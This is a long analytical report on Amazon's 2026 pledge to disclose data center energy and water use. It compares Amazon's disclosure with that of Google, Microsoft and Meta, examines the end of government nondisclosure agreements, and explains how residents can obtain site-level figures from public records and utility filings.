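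Latitude Media wrote in June 2026 that only Google and Meta reported water use for every municipality where they operate. Microsoft followed in July with a table of electricity and water use at 29 locations, which its *2025 Environmental Data Fact Sheet* (2025) had not included. Amazon is now the only one of the four that has not published a list of its data center locations and their water use.

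Microsoft's entry for Phoenix shows what a local official can learn from such a table:

| Location | Electricity (MWh) | Water withdrawn (million liters) | Water replenished (million liters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix, Arizona | 954,206 | 981 | 2,675 |

Microsoft's data centers in Phoenix drew an average of 109 megawatts and withdrew about 710,000 gallons of water a day. They used 1.03 liters per kilowatt-hour, nearly four times the company's published worldwide WUE, after their water efficiency had improved by 23% in a year, according to Microsoft (2026). In Dublin, Microsoft used more electricity but withdrew only 18 million liters in a year, or 0.014 liters per kilowatt-hour. A Phoenix resident who relied on Microsoft's worldwide average would badly underestimate local water use, and the same could be true of Amazon's average.

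Microsoft's table, however, covers only data centers that the company owns, and it leaves out the water and electricity Microsoft uses to test new buildings before they open. A "location" in the table is a metropolitan area or regional cluster, so one row can combine several campuses.

Meta goes further by naming each site and giving several years of figures. At Stanton Springs, Georgia, its electricity use rose 22% in 2024, while its water withdrawals rose from 61 million liters to 146 million. Neither an efficiency ratio nor a national total would have shown that increase. Meta reports its leased sites only as a combined line, so a town that hosts one can't find that site's figures.

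Google's site figures show that water use can be concentrated at a single campus. Its campus in Council Bluffs, Iowa, withdrew 1.1 billion gallons in 2021, according to Trellis' *Sip or guzzle*. That is 44% of what Amazon says all its data centers worldwide withdrew in 2025.

The same article gives an average of 450,000 gallons a day for Google's data centers, but this isn't comparable to Garman's figure of less than 13,000 for Amazon because the two averages count different things. At 450,000 gallons a day, Google's 2021 total of 4.3 billion gallons corresponds to only about 26 data centers, so Google must have been counting whole campuses. Dividing Amazon's total by Garman's average gives more than 500 data centers. Amazon's average per campus would be much higher than 13,000 gallons a day.

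### Comparing the water that companies return

Amazon reports that it is 75% of the way to being water positive. Google says on the highlights page for its *2026 Environmental Report* (2026) that it replenished 78% of its freshwater consumption. The two percentages are not directly comparable because Amazon divides by withdrawals and Google by consumption, which is smaller. Both exclude some recycled or other non-fresh water from the calculation.

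The table below puts the four companies on the same two bases, without those exclusions.

| Company | Water returned (billion liters) | Share of withdrawal | Share of consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 2025 | About 6.4 | 68% | About 100% |
| Google, 2025 | 29.1 | About 58% | 71% |
| Microsoft, fiscal 2025 | 6.2 | 47% | 76% |
| Meta, 2024 | 6.5 | 115% | 207% |

Amazon's share of consumption is based on the assumption that its data centers evaporate two-thirds of the water they withdraw. The figure for Microsoft's returned water is the sum of the amounts the company lists for its data center locations.

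Amazon may already have reached its goal if measured by Google's method. It deserves credit for choosing a stricter method than Google's. Meta has the highest percentages partly because it uses the least water. None of these percentages shows whether the water went back to where it came from. Meta's consumption in highly stressed areas rose 24% in 2025, although its total consumption fell.

### What the auditors checked

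Deloitte gave limited assurance on Microsoft's companywide energy and water totals in a statement dated 9 July 2026, which Microsoft prints in full in its fact sheet. The review did not cover the table of locations, so no auditor has checked the figures that are most useful locally.

Ernst & Young gave limited assurance on selected figures in Meta's index for 2024, and Google has obtained limited assurance for selected energy and water data in past reports. The auditor's statements Amazon has published do not include one for water. None of the four companies has reasonable assurance for its water total.

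Limited assurance doesn't rule out large errors. Microsoft's latest fact sheet puts its fiscal 2024 water withdrawals at 11.6 billion liters, after the company found water volumes it had missed and changed some of its methods. If the 2.7 billion gallons reported in Trellis was the original figure for that year, the revision added about 13% to a number Deloitte had already reviewed. Microsoft handled this properly by revising its figures for every year back to 2020 and explaining why.

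Meta's index seems to contain a simpler mistake. It lists water consumption in 2021 as 162 million liters for data centers and 2,406 million for offices, which would mean that offices used 15 times as much. The same two numbers appear in another table as consumption in areas with and without water stress, so someone probably copied them into the wrong rows. Readers can easily spot errors like this in a multi-year series because the figures for neighboring years are very different. They can't check Amazon's single total this way.

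### What Google and Meta promised in October

Google and Meta announced more openness in October 2026, soon after Amazon's pledge, but neither promised new data on energy or water. Cooter (2026) reports in *Hyperscalers allow more scrutiny of controversial data center plans* that Google has stopped using nondisclosure agreements. Meta said only that it was reviewing its use of them, after criticism of its secrecy over Hyperion, a data center project in Louisiana. Microsoft had announced in March that it would stop using such agreements when choosing and developing sites.

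These promises to drop nondisclosure agreements apply earlier in a project than annual reports, which come out after a data center has opened. A nondisclosure agreement can keep residents from learning who wants to build, and how much water and power the developer has asked for, while officials can still say no. Dropping the agreements could therefore help a town that is considering a proposal more than annual totals would, provided the company also answers questions about expected water and power use.

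Google has separately committed to keep publishing annual water use for its data center locations. This commitment is closer to Amazon's pledge than anything Google or Meta announced in October, and the figures are more detailed than a worldwide total.

### What the pledge would change

De Vries-Gao ranked the four companies on transparency for Axios in July. Meta came first, and Google and Microsoft nearly tied for second. Amazon came last because it published the fewest measures. De Vries-Gao noted that the company did not publish its total electricity use. The ranking did not measure how well the data centers perform, and Amazon had the best water efficiency of the four.

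The pledge would fill that gap. A figure for data centers alone would be slightly more useful than Google's and Microsoft's headline figures, which cover electricity use across the whole company. The pledge would also start a yearly series for water, although in 2027 Amazon will have two years of totals, while Microsoft and Meta should each have at least seven.

Amazon would still trail in three areas that the pledge doesn't mention. Google, Microsoft and Meta all publish water consumption and figures by location, and Meta also reports the water used to generate its electricity. Figures by location would matter most to the communities that Amazon's Data Center Commitment is aimed at. Amazon already has the water data, and competition doesn't seem to be much of an obstacle to publishing it, since Microsoft went from no local table to one covering 29 locations in a year.

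The promised energy total could also make Amazon's renewable claim easier to check. Microsoft publishes both its electricity use (37.0 TWh) and the renewable electricity it bought or generated to match it (34.5 TWh), so readers can see that it relied on renewable power already in the grid for the last 7% of its 100% claim. Amazon would also need to publish how much renewable electricity it bought or generated, for the whole company, before readers could check its claim in the same way.

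## What local critics asked for and how far the pledge meets it

Before officials vote on a proposed data center, nearby residents usually want to know who is behind it and how much water and power it will need. Annual reports come too late for that. Amazon responded to this complaint in another part of its Data Center Commitment, which ends nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) with government agencies.

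### Project Blue and the secrecy agreement in Pima County

Pima County, Arizona, signed a nondisclosure agreement on 1 March 2023 for Project Blue, the disputed complex near Tucson. According to the Arizona Daily Star, the agreement's definition of confidential information covered even the "existence" of discussions. The text referred only to an "undisclosed counterparty" that might buy or rent the site, but a line at the top named Amazon Web Services.

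In June 2025 the county's supervisors voted 3–2 to sell land for the project. Records later showed that the county had agreed to keep AWS's involvement confidential for up to five years, according to Novaknown's *Amazon Drops Government NDAs After Keeping County Data-Center Talks Secret* (2026). AZ Luminaria (2025) reported that the county had also agreed not to tell its own personnel who the final user was unless the law required it. Staff who didn't know the company's name couldn't check how much water and power its other sites used.

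The agreement didn't override public-records law. But if someone requested the information, the county had to give the company ten days' notice so that the company could ask a court to block the release.

In September 2025 Pima County changed its rules and must now disclose companies' names before any county body votes. If that rule had applied earlier, residents would have known about Amazon before the land sale, but they still might not have had a forecast of the site's water and power use.

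It isn't clear that Amazon will ever use the Project Blue site. Beale, the developer, told AZ Luminaria that it had no agreements with AWS. If another company rents it, the site's energy and water use won't appear in Amazon's annual figures. The county's rule doesn't have this weakness, because it applies to every company.

### Requests from Virginia, Seattle and national groups

In Orange County, Virginia, the Piedmont Environmental Council sued for records about a proposed development that included data centers. Novaknown reports that the county then handed over nondisclosure agreements that 10 local officials had signed for Amazon's benefit.

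*Amazon's answer to data center backlash* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that officials in nearby Loudoun County are objecting to a different Amazon project. Amazon wants to build 800,000 square feet of data centers on a former George Washington University campus. The officials already know who the applicant is, so the end of NDAs does little for them. They need to know what those buildings would use, but the water total Amazon publishes for Virginia covers the whole state.

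Seattle enacted a one-year moratorium on data centers in June 2026. Some Amazon employees had pushed for it, according to *Amazon’s data centers used 2.5 billion gallons of water last year* (Bonifield, 2026). An internal group, Amazon Employees for Climate Justice, had published an open letter in November 2025. The group asked Amazon to run all its data centers on 100% local renewable power and to include non-manager employees in working groups on AI (Fortune, 2026).

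The employees' goal goes well beyond disclosure. The carbon-free percentage Amazon has promised wouldn't even show whether it was moving toward that goal unless Amazon broke the figure down by grid.

National groups have focused on secrecy. Noël, in *The Secret Data Center Buildout*, written for the consumer group Public Citizen, argues that companies conceal projects until developers have permits and subsidies, when it is often too late for residents to have a say. The American Economic Liberties Project (2025), which campaigns against corporate concentration, argues similarly and adds that taxpayers subsidize many, if not all, new data centers. The environmental activist Erin Brockovich has said that a lack of transparency is the complaint she hears most, according to InternetUA's *AWS припинила використовувати угоди про нерозголошення для дата-центрів* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a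 BBC report.

In an interview Amazon published in March 2026, Tessie Petion, who handles the company's talks with investors on environmental and social issues, told Brandon Oyer that shareholders also wanted to understand how Amazon managed data center growth alongside its energy and water use. A worldwide total is more useful to investors than to residents, because investors own a share of the whole company.

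The table compares these requests, and some related ones from water planners and researchers, with Amazon's October commitment.

| Request | October commitment | What Amazon already provides |
|---|---|---|
| Information before approval | Met in part: no new NDAs with agencies, but no promise of forecasts | Open houses and statements about some planned sites |
| Figures for each site | Not mentioned | Water totals for some states |
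| Water use on the busiest day | Not mentioned | Annual totals and averages |
| Source of the water | Not mentioned | A worldwide figure for reclaimed water and descriptions of some sites |
| Indirect water use | Not mentioned | No figure |
| Independent verification | Not mentioned | A statement that an auditor checks its water data |
| Legal enforceability | None | None for its water and energy reporting |
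| Local renewable power | Met in part: a yearly carbon-free percentage, for an unstated area | A companywide renewable percentage |

### What the end of NDAs does and doesn't open

Inside the Suits quotes Amazon as saying, "We no longer use nondisclosure agreements with the government agencies we work with". Officials who have not signed such an agreement can answer residents' questions about a project, which is a real gain for places where Amazon has not yet started talks.

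The pledge may do nothing for places where talks began earlier. Novaknown notes that Amazon hasn't said whether it has released agencies from agreements already signed. A five-year agreement from March 2023 would run until March 2028. Amazon could settle this with a short letter to each agency, which would be an easy way to show that it meant what it said.

Contractors are a larger gap. Wired reported on an NDA with a contractor on an Amazon project. According to Novaknown, Amazon did not answer when Wired asked whether the new policy covered contractors negotiating on its behalf.

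Amazon is preparing a 3,000-acre site in Wharton County, Texas, for a $10 billion campus near Boling, a town of fewer than 400 people. County officials signed an NDA with VisionFirst Advisors, a consultancy whose earlier work includes Amazon projects, according to CRE Daily's *Amazon's $10B Houston Data Center Project Hits Snags*. If Amazon's policy covers only agreements that Amazon itself signs, a county could still sign an NDA like this one without Amazon violating the policy.

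Companies can also hide their identity without an NDA. Courier Texas reports that some technology companies use shell companies in public filings, so even an official who is free to talk may not know whose project it is.

Inside the Suits suggests looking for an NDA that a county signed with a developer after 2 October 2026 as a simple test. The test works well if Amazon's name is on the agreement. If the other party is a consultant or developer, someone would first have to show that it was acting for Amazon.

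Even without secrecy, a company can wait a long time to talk to residents. Crusoe, which is building a very large data center in Abilene, Texas, told state grid officials that local outreach typically begins after it has secured land and started on contractors and financing, according to Courier Texas. By then the company has spent a lot of money and has less room to change the plan. Amazon has lifted a restriction on what officials can say, but it hasn't promised to approach them any earlier or to give them figures when it does.

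### Why an annual average doesn't answer a town's question

A site can use far more water on a hot day than its daily average for the year. The following example illustrates this using Amazon's worldwide averages for 2025, and is not a forecast for a real site.

Suppose a data center has a capacity of 100 megawatts, including cooling, and draws 90% of that on average. With a PUE of 1.14 and a WUE of 0.12, its yearly water use is:

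100 MW × 0.9 × 8,760 hours = 788,400 MWh of electricity

788,400 MWh ÷ 1.14 = about 692,000 MWh for the computers

692 million kWh × 0.12 liters = 83 million liters, or 22 million gallons

The annual figure averages about 60,000 gallons a day. But Amazon says its data centers use no water for cooling about 90% of the time. If the site used all its water on the hottest 10% of days, it would need about 600,000 gallons on each of them.

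A town of 10,000 people might use a million gallons of water a day. Officials who relied on the annual average would expect the data center to add 6% to demand. But on a hot day, when residents were also using more water, it would add 60%.

The rate of water use within a day matters too. Amazon now uses water to cool incoming air only above about 85°F, according to Water Technology's *Amazon reports industry-leading data center water efficiency*. If the temperature stayed above that for ten hours, the site would draw 1,000 gallons a minute during that time. Amazon could reduce this peak by filling storage tanks overnight, and a town could make that a condition of approval, but only if its officials knew about the peak beforehand.

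The result also depends heavily on which average one uses. One version of AWS's *Indiana Sustainability Fact Sheet* (2026) gives a North American WUE of 0.08, while the *California Sustainability Fact Sheet* (2026) gives 0.39 for AWS's Northern California data centers, down from 0.51 in 2024.

| WUE in the example | Gallons a year | Average day | Hot day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 (North America) | 14.6 million | 40,000 | 400,000 |
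| 0.12 (worldwide) | 22 million | 60,000 | 600,000 |
| 0.39 (Northern California) | 71 million | 195,000 | 1.95 million |

The hot-day figure in the last row is probably too high. A data center that uses that much water in a year is likely to use it on more than a tenth of days, and so to use less on each of those days.

Amazon's newest designs use much less water over a year, but their peak use falls less. Project Rainier, the 2.2-gigawatt campus in northern Indiana, is supposed to need water on only seven to eleven days a year. Another version of AWS's Indiana sheet lists a design WUE of 0.01 and a design PUE of 1.08. Those numbers appear under the heading "Georgia", but AWS's Georgia sheet lists a design WUE of 0.04, so someone probably reused the Georgia page without changing the heading.

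At 90% of its full capacity and with those design values, Rainier would use about 42 million gallons a year, or roughly 4 to 6 million gallons a day if spread over seven to eleven days. The ratio of 0.01 is so heavily rounded that the real amount could be 50% lower or higher. Still, local officials who saw only that excellent ratio would not know that the campus might need millions of gallons on a hot day.

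Amazon could deal with most of this by also publishing each site's highest daily water withdrawal for the year. For proposed sites, it could publish the designers' estimate.

### Where the water comes from and who checks the figures

The source of a data center's water can matter as much as the volume, because using drinking water competes with household supply and using treated wastewater doesn't. Courier Texas reported that officials in Hood County, Texas, rejected a developer's concept plan, citing a lack of information about where the water would come from, and that the developer sued the county.

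Amazon sometimes names the source of its water. Its Northern California data centers cool with recycled water, so their high ratio of 0.39 looks worse than it is. According to WaterWorld, the company uses reclaimed wastewater at 26 data centers and plans to extend this to more than 130. For a planned campus in Pecos County, Texas, Amazon says it will use water unsuitable for drinking or irrigation and look into using produced water, the salty water that comes up with oil and gas. The statement does not include the amount of water.

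An existing reporting standard, GRI 303, requires organizations that follow it to break down their water withdrawals by source, and recommends that they do so for each facility in areas of water stress, according to TechInformed. Even the data that AWS gives its customers doesn't include the source of the water. If Amazon followed the standard's recommendation, people in water-stressed areas would get most of what they have asked for.

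Some critics also want Amazon to count more kinds of water use. InternetUA mentions the water used to generate electricity and to manufacture chips. Chip factories are usually far from the data center, so their water use belongs in a global assessment and matters little to a town's decision.

Researchers have also called for independent studies of data centers' water and energy use. Opponents still complained of a lack of independent data after Amazon's announcement, according to the French report *Data centers* (24matins, 2026). An audit would only partly satisfy them, because the auditor checks Amazon's numbers against Amazon's own records and definitions. An independent researcher could ask other questions, such as how much water a site draws in a dry August, but would need data for individual sites.

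The Pecos County campus is also a good test of the employees' request for local renewable power. Amazon has confirmed that it plans to run the campus on one of the country's largest gas-fired power plants, according to E&E News' *Amazon to run West Texas data center on massive gas plant*. Amazon says that it will move the campus to the grid when a connection becomes available and that it is exploring solar power and batteries on the site.

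InternetUA reports that Amazon's planned Texas data center has a permit to emit up to 33 million tons of carbon dioxide a year. That is about 40% of the footprint Amazon reported for 2025, though actual emissions may be much lower. With annual matching, Amazon could buy enough wind and solar power elsewhere to keep reporting a high percentage of carbon-free energy even if this campus ran almost entirely on gas.

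### A promise that nobody can enforce

No town can sue Amazon for breaking its reporting pledge, but in Indiana a rule approved by regulators backs up one of Amazon's other assurances.

Amazon says it guarantees payment to the utility Indiana Michigan Power for at least 80% of its projected demand, whether or not it uses the power. Inside the Suits found the same 80% in the utility's tariff, the price rules that state regulators approve. The tariff applies to every customer that takes at least 70 megawatts at one site, and it requires contracts of at least 12 years. Amazon would still have to pay if it withdrew the guarantee.

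Local governments could do something similar with water and energy data. A county selling land or granting a tax break can write annual and peak-day reporting into the contract, with a penalty for missing a deadline. This only works before the county approves the project, because it has much less to offer afterward. A county also has little bargaining power if it thinks the developer will go to the next county instead, which is an argument for a statewide rule.

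Moratoriums are another way to gain bargaining power. New York paused new large data centers in July 2026, a month after Seattle's moratorium, and Garman counts more than 100 moratoriums under consideration nationwide. A pause gives officials time to write disclosure rules, but it also delays projects whose developers have been open about them.

### Testing Amazon's defense

Amazon's case rests partly on efficiency. Oyer's view that efficiency is the metric to focus on is hard to reconcile with Amazon's own figures for Indiana and California. The Indiana design is 39 times more water-efficient than the Northern California data centers. But by the estimate above, Rainier at full size would use about 42 million gallons a year, close to the 41 million gallons or so that all of AWS's California data centers withdrew in 2025.

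Amazon also says that data centers use little water compared with other industries. Garman writes that they account for about 0.5% of direct industrial water use in the United States, and that the country's golf courses use about 200 times as much water as all of Amazon's data centers. This would put golf courses at about 500 billion gallons a year, or about 31 million gallons for each of the roughly 16,000 courses, compared with 22 million in the example of a 100-megawatt data center.

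Comparing a data center's water use to a golf course's holds up better locally than one might expect. A town that has accepted a golf course without worrying about its water has no strong reason to be alarmed by the annual use of one medium-sized data center. But many courses irrigate with untreated or recycled water, and a course can skip watering during a shortage. A data center that relies on evaporation needs the most water on the days when the town can least spare it. Axios said more broadly in June that such comparisons may do little to ease concerns in places where many large projects are arriving at once.

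Garman also argues that misinformation drives much of the opposition and cites reports that other countries are spreading it deliberately. Among other corrections, the post fairly disputes the common claim that a typical data center uses five million gallons of water a day. Garman puts the typical figure at about 170,000 gallons and Amazon's average at less than 13,000. The estimate for Rainier suggests that a very large campus might still reach five million gallons on its hottest days.

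The post's argument about electricity prices is weaker. Garman calls it "misleading and convenient scapegoating" to blame data centers for driving up all energy rates, and says that where rates are rising, the main cause is an old grid. But InternetUA reports that an independent watchdog recently named data centers as the main factor behind a 76% yearly price increase in the largest US grid. If the watchdog meant wholesale prices, which make up only part of a household's bill, the two statements don't directly contradict each other, but residents who blame data centers for higher prices still have some basis for doing so.

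Better data would be the best way to counter misinformation. For years, people who wanted totals for the energy and water use of Amazon's data centers had to rely on outside estimates.

Companies usually defend secrecy as a way to keep rivals from learning their plans before they announce them, and NDAs are common in other kinds of economic development deals, according to NBC News' *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (2025). This argument is reasonable while a company is still buying land, since sellers would raise their prices if they knew Amazon was the buyer. The argument is much weaker once a public body has to vote, and it hardly applies to a data center that has been running for a year.

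TJ Ciccone of Oracle told Bisnow that a data center has to go through a public process that exposes all the information about it, "NDA or not". Project Blue partly supports this claim. The project faced heavy public scrutiny, and Beale switched from water cooling to air cooling. But the supervisors had already voted to sell the land while the county kept Amazon's name confidential.

Security is a good reason to withhold floor plans or the routes of power cables, but a campus's yearly water total would probably not help an attacker, who can already find the site on satellite images. Google, Microsoft and Meta all publish local figures, so they evidently consider the risk acceptable.

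### Reactions to the October announcement

Representative Jamie Raskin, a Maryland Democrat, opened an inquiry into the use of data center NDAs by Amazon and three other companies on 30 September, two days before Amazon's post. Novaknown calls the timing of the company's reversal "hard to miss". The inquiry may have affected the timing of the announcement, but the months of local opposition probably mattered more. Two days is very little time to devise a package that includes $1 billion in spending, and Kara Hurst had already promised more transparency the week before the inquiry began.

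The pressure continued after the announcement. In November WSB-TV's *Amazon, Microsoft and Google pledge more transparency on data center* (2026) reported that the Atlanta station had uncovered NDAs between technology companies and Georgia governments that kept information about data centers from the public. Amazon, Microsoft and Google responded by promising more transparency. One agreement, between Google and a local water and sewer authority, contained many pages of redactions, which shows that residents may still be unable to read a water contract even after a company has stopped asking for NDAs.

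Public opinion will be slow to change. About 6 in 10 Americans support limiting the number of new data centers, and a majority are very or extremely concerned about the effect on local electricity prices or water supplies (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon to invest $1B into data center communities amid backlash*). In Virginia, where Amazon has its largest concentration of data centers, only 35% of people polled in March said they would be comfortable with a new one (poll cited by Osmonbekov).

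The only local reporting Amazon has promised is on community projects. It will work with county officials to choose the projects and provide yearly funding "with transparent reporting on outcomes", according to Garman's post, as quoted by Osmonbekov. A county may therefore receive an annual account of the parks and fire equipment Amazon paid for, but no figure for the water used by Amazon's data centers there.

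## Finding figures for a single site in public records and under disclosure laws

Amazon doesn't publish water or energy figures for individual data centers, but it can't run one without giving some of those figures to other organizations. A city or water district reads the water meter, a utility sends the power bill, and a state agency issues permits for the generators. Anyone can request many of these records. The best starting point is the name of the company on the accounts, because every later search depends on it.

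### Finding the name on the account

Amazon's name may not appear on a deed or water bill. Many of its American data centers belong to a subsidiary, Amazon Data Services, Inc., and older records may use the name Vadata, Inc. County property records list the owner of each parcel, and the state's business register lists that company's officers and mailing address, which can connect an unfamiliar name to Amazon. If a landlord owns the building, the building and air permits sometimes name the company that will run it.

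In The Dalles, Oregon, Google's data centers got their water through an account in the name of Design LLC, according to the settlement attached to Wasco County Circuit Court's *Stipulated General Judgment of Dismissal* (2022). A clerk who searched the billing system for "Google" could have replied in good faith that the city had no such customer. A records request should therefore list street addresses and parcel numbers as well as every company name.

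This search often fails for leased buildings. If the landlord holds the utility accounts and has several tenants, the meter readings cover all of them, and an outsider can't work out Amazon's share. For a planned site, the owner may be a developer that hasn't announced a tenant, as with Project Blue.

### Asking for the water bills

The most useful water records are the monthly meter readings for every account at the site over several years. They show how much higher use is in summer, but not how much the site uses on the hottest day. Records of the volume the site sends to the sewer are also useful, because subtracting that from the water it takes in gives a rough figure for consumption. The site's water service agreement may set the most water the supplier has to deliver in a day, which is often the closest public figure to peak use.

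A request can fail for several reasons:

- The supplier is a private company, which public-records laws usually don't cover.
- State law protects the billing records of individual customers.
- The supplier accepts the company's argument that its water use is a trade secret.
- The data center gets its water from its own wells or a reservoir, so the city has no bills to release.

The last of these could happen at a campus Amazon is planning near Glen Rose, Texas, next to the Comanche Peak nuclear plant. Amazon says the campus will use outside air for cooling for roughly 84% of the year and otherwise use water from an industrial reservoir, under rights leased from Vistra, which owns the land. The campus could therefore need cooling water for the equivalent of 58 days a year without receiving a city water bill.

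In that case, a resident could check the state's water-rights records, because Texas requires holders of surface water rights to report their use every year. But if Vistra files one report for the whole reservoir, that report will combine the data center's use with other industrial use. The resident would also need to ask for the lease, and a private lease isn't a public record unless someone has filed it with a public agency.

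### How The Dalles released Google's water records

In September 2021 Mike Rogoway, a business reporter at The Oregonian, asked the city of The Dalles how much water it had supplied to Google's account in 2020. The city refused to tell him, arguing that the figure was a trade secret, which Oregon law allows a city to withhold, and that a nondisclosure agreement with Google prevented its release (Deschutes River Alliance, *The Dalles sues to keep Google's water use a secret*). The mayor, Richard Mays, later said Google had worried that competitors would learn how it cooled its servers (KNKX, 2022).

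The newspaper took the refusal to the county's district attorney, who found that the city had not shown the number to be a trade secret and ordered its release. The city then sued Rogoway and the newspaper on 29 October 2021 to keep the number secret, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *City of The Dalles v. Rogoway*. Google had agreed to pay the city's legal bills, according to the committee's *Google uses a lot of water in Oregon’s city of The Dalles*, so the city risked little of its own money by refusing.

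Google changed its mind, and the city settled in December 2022. The Oregonian had asked for one year of figures and received ten, from 2012 through 2021. The city also agreed to release annual totals for later years on request and paid $53,173 toward the newspaper's legal costs.

The records showed that Google's water use in The Dalles had nearly tripled in five years and that its data centers consumed more than a quarter of all the water used in the city. Tampa Free Press reports Google's own figures for 2021 as 358.3 million gallons withdrawn and 83.8 million discharged, which leaves 274.5 million consumed. The 2021 withdrawals average about 980,000 gallons a day and are 48% more than Amazon reports for all its Oregon data centers in 2025.

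A competitor probably couldn't have learned much about Google's cooling from a yearly total. Google seems to have reached the same view, because it told the Associated Press it would no longer treat water use at any of its American data centers as a trade secret.

The case has limited value as a precedent because no judge ruled on whether a data center's water use can be a trade secret, and neither side admitted being wrong. The Dalles kept the right to claim the trade-secret exemption again, including for readings from individual meters. A city in another state could still refuse a similar request on the same grounds.

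The settlement does provide good wording for a request, though. It defines annual use as the total of all meter readings in a calendar year for accounts associated with the company, released as one number. Asking for that total avoids arguments about individual buildings, and the supplier can produce it from its billing system in minutes.

Amazon's water records in Oregon would be a natural next test. The company has many data centers in the east of the state, where the same public-records law applies, and it already publishes a total for Oregon, so it would struggle to argue that a town's total is a trade secret. The 2025 totals from all its suppliers should add up to about 241.5 million gallons. A large shortfall would suggest that some accounts are under other names or that some sites have their own supply. The closest Amazon case so far is the lawsuit in Orange County, Virginia, but it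 produced nondisclosure agreements, not meter readings.

### What utility filings reveal about electricity

Electricity bills are harder to get than water bills because most large American electric utilities are private companies. These utilities must file their prices with a state commission, which usually puts the documents online. Useful search terms include the name of the data center's subsidiary, the utility's rates for very large customers, and any application to build a substation or power line nearby, which often gives the number of megawatts the customer has asked for.

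Some large customers negotiate a special contract with the utility instead of paying a standard rate. *Extracting Profits from the Public* (Martin and Peskoe, 2025) investigates how utilities can use other customers' bills to fund discounts for companies such as Amazon. Utilities commonly black out the price and capacity in these special contracts. In many states, a person or group can join the regulatory case and read the full contract after signing a confidentiality agreement, but they then can't publish it.

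The Indiana Michigan Power tariff behind Amazon's 80% payment guarantee is a good example of what a standard rate reveals. It covers customers with at least 70 megawatts at one site or, as Inside the Suits found, 150 megawatts across several. Each customer contracts for a certain capacity, and the utility charges partly by "billing demand", which is normally the customer's highest draw during the month. Under these terms, billing demand can't be lower than the larger of two amounts:

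- 80% of the contracted capacity
- 80% of the customer's highest demand in the past 11 months

Because both percentages are the same, past demand sets the minimum only if the customer has exceeded its contracted capacity. In most months the contract sets it. A data center that contracted for 500 megawatts would pay like this:

| Stage | Highest demand in the month (MW) | Billing demand (MW) |
|---|---|---|
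| First year, most halls still empty | 150 | 400 |
| Second year | 380 | 400 |
| Full operation | 470 | 470 |

The first two bills are for the same demand, although the site drew more than twice as much power in the second year. The minimum protects other customers, who might otherwise have to pay for lines and power plants that a data center asked for and didn't use. For the same reason, the utility charges an exit fee if a customer cuts its contracted capacity by more than 20%.

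Contracted capacity is a poor measure of actual use because a company reserves enough for its busiest hour and for servers it may not install for years. If the site in the example drew 120 megawatts on average in its first year, it would use about 1.05 terawatt-hours (TWh) that year. Multiplying its contracted 500 megawatts by the hours in a year gives 4.38 TWh, more than four times as much. Capacity is still useful to know because it is roughly the most power the site can take, and the utility has to plan for that amount.

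The tariff contains no figures for Amazon, so a resident would need the company's contract with the utility to find them. In northwestern Indiana, Amazon has an agreement with another utility, NIPSCO, to add up to 3 gigawatts to the grid. Data centers drawing 3 gigawatts all year would use about 26 TWh, at least a quarter of what all of Amazon's data centers worldwide probably used in 2025. That amount doesn't belong in an estimate of Amazon's use until the data centers are running.

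In much of Texas, commission filings are less useful because large customers buy power from competing sellers under private contracts. Amazon's campus near Glen Rose will get its electricity from the neighboring nuclear plant.

A utility's yearly sales data can sometimes be used to estimate how much electricity a single data center uses. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) collects figures from companies that produce, deliver and sell electricity (EIA (2025)). On one of its surveys, Form 861, utilities report how much electricity they sell to homes, businesses and industry, and the EIA publishes the answers for each utility. If a rural utility's yearly sales to businesses rose from 300 to 1,100 gigawatt-hours after its first large data center opened, the data center probably drew about 90 megawatts on average.

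This method works well in places with few other large customers, such as eastern Oregon, where Umatilla Electric Cooperative supplies Amazon data centers. As a private cooperative, it can generally refuse a public-records request, but the federal data include its yearly sales. The method does not work for a utility as large as Dominion in Virginia, which serves data centers belonging to many companies.

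### What generator permits reveal

Nearly every large data center has diesel generators for power cuts, which usually need an air permit from a state or local agency. The permit normally lists the number of generators, their size, the emissions standard they meet, and how many hours they may run or how much fuel they may burn. Virginia's environmental agency keeps an online list of its air permits for data centers. Permits for new Amazon sites can also be used to check the company's promise to use Tier 4 generators.

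The backup generators give a rough upper limit on a site's electricity use, because a data center usually has enough of them to run everything. Suppose a permit covers 60 generators of 2.5 megawatts each, or 150 megawatts in all. If the operator keeps a fifth in reserve, the site can't need much more than 120 megawatts. Its average draw is probably well below that, and could be less than half while servers are still being installed.

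These permits can't show how much electricity comes from the grid, and they can't show how long the generators ran because they only set limits. The agency's yearly emissions inventory or inspection reports are better sources for generator run times.

A company has weaker grounds for keeping emissions data secret than water data, because the federal Clean Air Act doesn't allow emissions data to be a trade secret. The more common problem is that a search misses some of the permits. One campus may have several permits from different years, and another company may hold the permit for a gas plant that powers the site. Some states also allow smaller installations to operate under a general permit, which contains little information about any one site.

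### What the new federal rules would add

President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act on 3 December 2026, according to CBS News' *What to know about the bipartisan permitting reform law* (2026). The law mostly concerns permits for energy projects, but it also requires utilities to report their electricity sales to data centers separately, according to Edwards' *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (2026), written when the Senate passed the bill. 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of foreign reports, explains that the law requires the EIA to add these sales to Form 861.

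A utility's total for data centers would be more reliable than a guess based on a jump in its business sales. If the utility has only one data center customer, the total would be that customer's use. The agency could decide to withhold the number in such cases to protect the customer, and residents of small towns have good reason to object if it proposes doing so.

The other federal project would collect data directly from data centers. On 27 November the EIA proposed a yearly survey, Form EIA-872, of every American data center designed for at least 1 megawatt of computing equipment. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that the agency expects about 1,400 respondents and plans to start in 2027 with data for 2026. People can comment on the proposal until 26 January 2027.

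Nearly all of Amazon's large American data centers would be above that threshold, and the survey would collect data on each facility, which goes well beyond Amazon's pledge. But the agency would publish only combined figures, under a federal law that protects the confidentiality of survey answers. A public-records request for Amazon's answers would almost certainly fail.

Amazon also might not have to answer, because the November notice doesn't specify whether answering is compulsory. In a letter of 9 April to Senator Elizabeth Warren, who had asked for a compulsory survey, the agency's administrator, Tristan Abbey, wrote that it would run voluntary trials and then develop a mandatory survey (EIA (2026)). The question of whether it's compulsory is worth raising in a comment, since outsiders couldn't find out if Amazon had declined a voluntary survey.

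Abbey's letter lists electricity use, on-site power generation, PUE and cooling systems among the topics of the trials, but not how much water a site uses. Anyone who wants federal water data could also raise this omission.

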